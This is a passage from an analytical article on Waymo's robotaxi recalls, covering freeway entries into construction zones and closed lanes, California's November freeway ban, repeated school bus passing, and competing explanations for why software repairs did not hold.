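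The department also cited an incident on Interstate 280 in San Francisco on 6 November. California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. A Waymo car tried to get past and briefly used the shoulder. It is not publicly known whether the car failed to recognise the patrol cars' purpose or recognised it and gave it too little weight. A car could detect every vehicle in that scene correctly and still treat the patrol cars as slow traffic to overtake.

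On 11 November the department barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in California. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones, and noted that the latest incidents came after an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrective actions. Waymo could still use the cars on city streets and test them on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. Before the department lifts the ban, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. Requiring this is better than accepting another description of a software change, but how much better depends largely on what evidence the department accepts.

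Waymo then halted driverless freeway trips in its other markets. It filed recall 26E086 on 19 November, together with the recall over officers' hand signals. As of 20 November it was still working on the remedy for closed lanes, The Straits Times reported.

### Why the incidents continued

Some of the repairs were probably too narrow. The November 2025 update corrected cars that recognised a school bus and then drove off to get out of its way. On 12 January, the car passed the bus because a remote assistant gave a wrong answer, and changing the car's priorities could not have prevented that. An engineer could fairly call this a different fault, but the result is what matters for safety, and a parent at the kerb could fairly say the fault had come back.

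The freeway recalls support the same conclusion. The June remedy concerned construction zones, and the November recall concerns closed lanes, a wider category. According to the amended filing of 2 July, the new software also responded better to emergency vehicles when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. Officers can run a traffic break anywhere, so that improvement would not have applied on Interstate 280 if there were no roadworks nearby.

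In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman blames haste, arguing that in all three histories Waymo kept driving after a quick fix that it said had handled the problem. He thinks the first Phoenix entry, on 11 April, should have set off an urgent review. Waymo's dates support him on this point, because its safety committee did not begin meeting until 20 April, the day after five more cars had done the same thing. But haste does not easily explain why cars still entered closed lanes in October, since Waymo had spent 37 days looking for root causes and preparing the software before it returned to freeways in June.

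More driving certainly played a part. Waymo's fleet drove about 2 million miles a week in October 2025 and nearly 4 million a week in the spring of 2026 (calculated), which would roughly double the number of incidents if the rate per mile stayed the same. But after a complete repair the rate would be zero, and more driving would not produce any incidents. More driving also raises the standard that repairs have to meet. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) links to reports that Waymo plans to expand its fleet fivefold, to 20,000 cars. With five times the driving, a repair would have to cut a fault's rate per mile by 80% just to keep the number of incidents the same.

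New software may also have weakened the repairs. A release caused the original school bus fault by changing how the cars predicted other road users, and another may explain the dates of the freeway incidents. AutoSpies mentions no entries in the 98 days between the return to freeways and 1 October, then 11 in the next 40 days. That contrast would be very unlikely if the risk had stayed the same. A release in September could have weakened the June repair. Equally, the cars may have driven more on freeways in the later period, since Waymo opened freeway service in Austin in September and may have brought its cars back to freeways slowly. The second recall may also cover only the incidents that Waymo chose to review. If the release dates of the software in the 11 cars became public, it would be fairly easy to tell these explanations apart.

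Koopman also offers an explanation that he labels speculation: once an end-to-end model has learned a bad habit, engineers may struggle to work out which data would remove it. This is plausible in general but fits the school bus filing poorly. Waymo named the features involved, identified a change in prediction that triggered them, and sent out a correction within weeks of finding the cause. That suggests engineers could still isolate and adjust part of the system, even if that part was itself learned. Koopman's explanation might fit the freeway entries of October and November better, but Waymo has not published their cause.

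Of these explanations, narrow repairs have the most direct support, and growth made the consequences more frequent. Together, these two are enough to explain the school bus incidents. They probably don't fully explain the freeway history, for which a change of software is the best additional explanation so far.

### The absence of collisions

Waymo's main reply is that the school bus fault caused no collisions and that the closed-lane events behind recall 26E086 caused no collisions or injuries. A spokesperson also told Engadget that the company's recalls are "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" as it moves into more complex environments.

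The incidents are rare. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, so 11 entries in 40 days come to about one per 260,000 trips (calculated), although the rate per freeway trip must be higher. In its school bus filing, Waymo also argued that the sensors and software for avoiding pedestrians kept working while a car drove past a bus. That protection is real, and it may be why no child was hit. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and four did so in front of the waiting Waymo car on 12 January. Waymo's safety board considered how often people do this before deciding on the recall, but the filing gives no figures, so the claim to be better than human drivers remains untested in public.

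Eleven entries without a collision are too few to show that the next one will be safe. They establish with 95% confidence only that the chance of a collision per entry is below about 24% (calculated, treating the entries as independent), and even a risk close to that would be unacceptable for a road crew. In some cases, the sensors that were supposed to protect the workers had also failed to recognise that there was a construction zone. Given these numbers, California's regulator was right to act before anyone was injured.

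### Repairs that appear to have held

The repairs from Waymo's older recalls have a better record. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* lists low-speed collisions with chains, gates and utility poles, and the problem with towed vehicles, which Waymo corrected by early 2024 after the Phoenix collisions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) describes the recall over chains and gates, which covered 1,212 vehicles with software from before 7 November 2024. None of Waymo's later recalls through November 2026 lists any of these faults, although the fleet has driven the great majority of its miles since then.

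This is modest evidence, because a fault can recur without leading to a second recall, and a car that clips a chain in an empty car park attracts less attention than one that passes a school bus. Still, if cars with the same software had kept hitting gates at the old rate, the collisions would probably have appeared in the crash reports that Waymo has to file.

The older faults may also have been easier to repair. A car should not ordinarily hit a gate or a pole, and engineers can test this repeatedly on a track. Whether a car should move when a bus is near depends on whether the bus driver needs to get past or is letting children off. Its response to cones depends on whether they close a lane or only narrow it. A repair to one of these judgements has to hold across many variations, and it can create the opposite fault. If Waymo's cars became too reluctant to move whenever a large vehicle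 with flashing lights was near, they would pass fewer school buses but might delay more ambulances.
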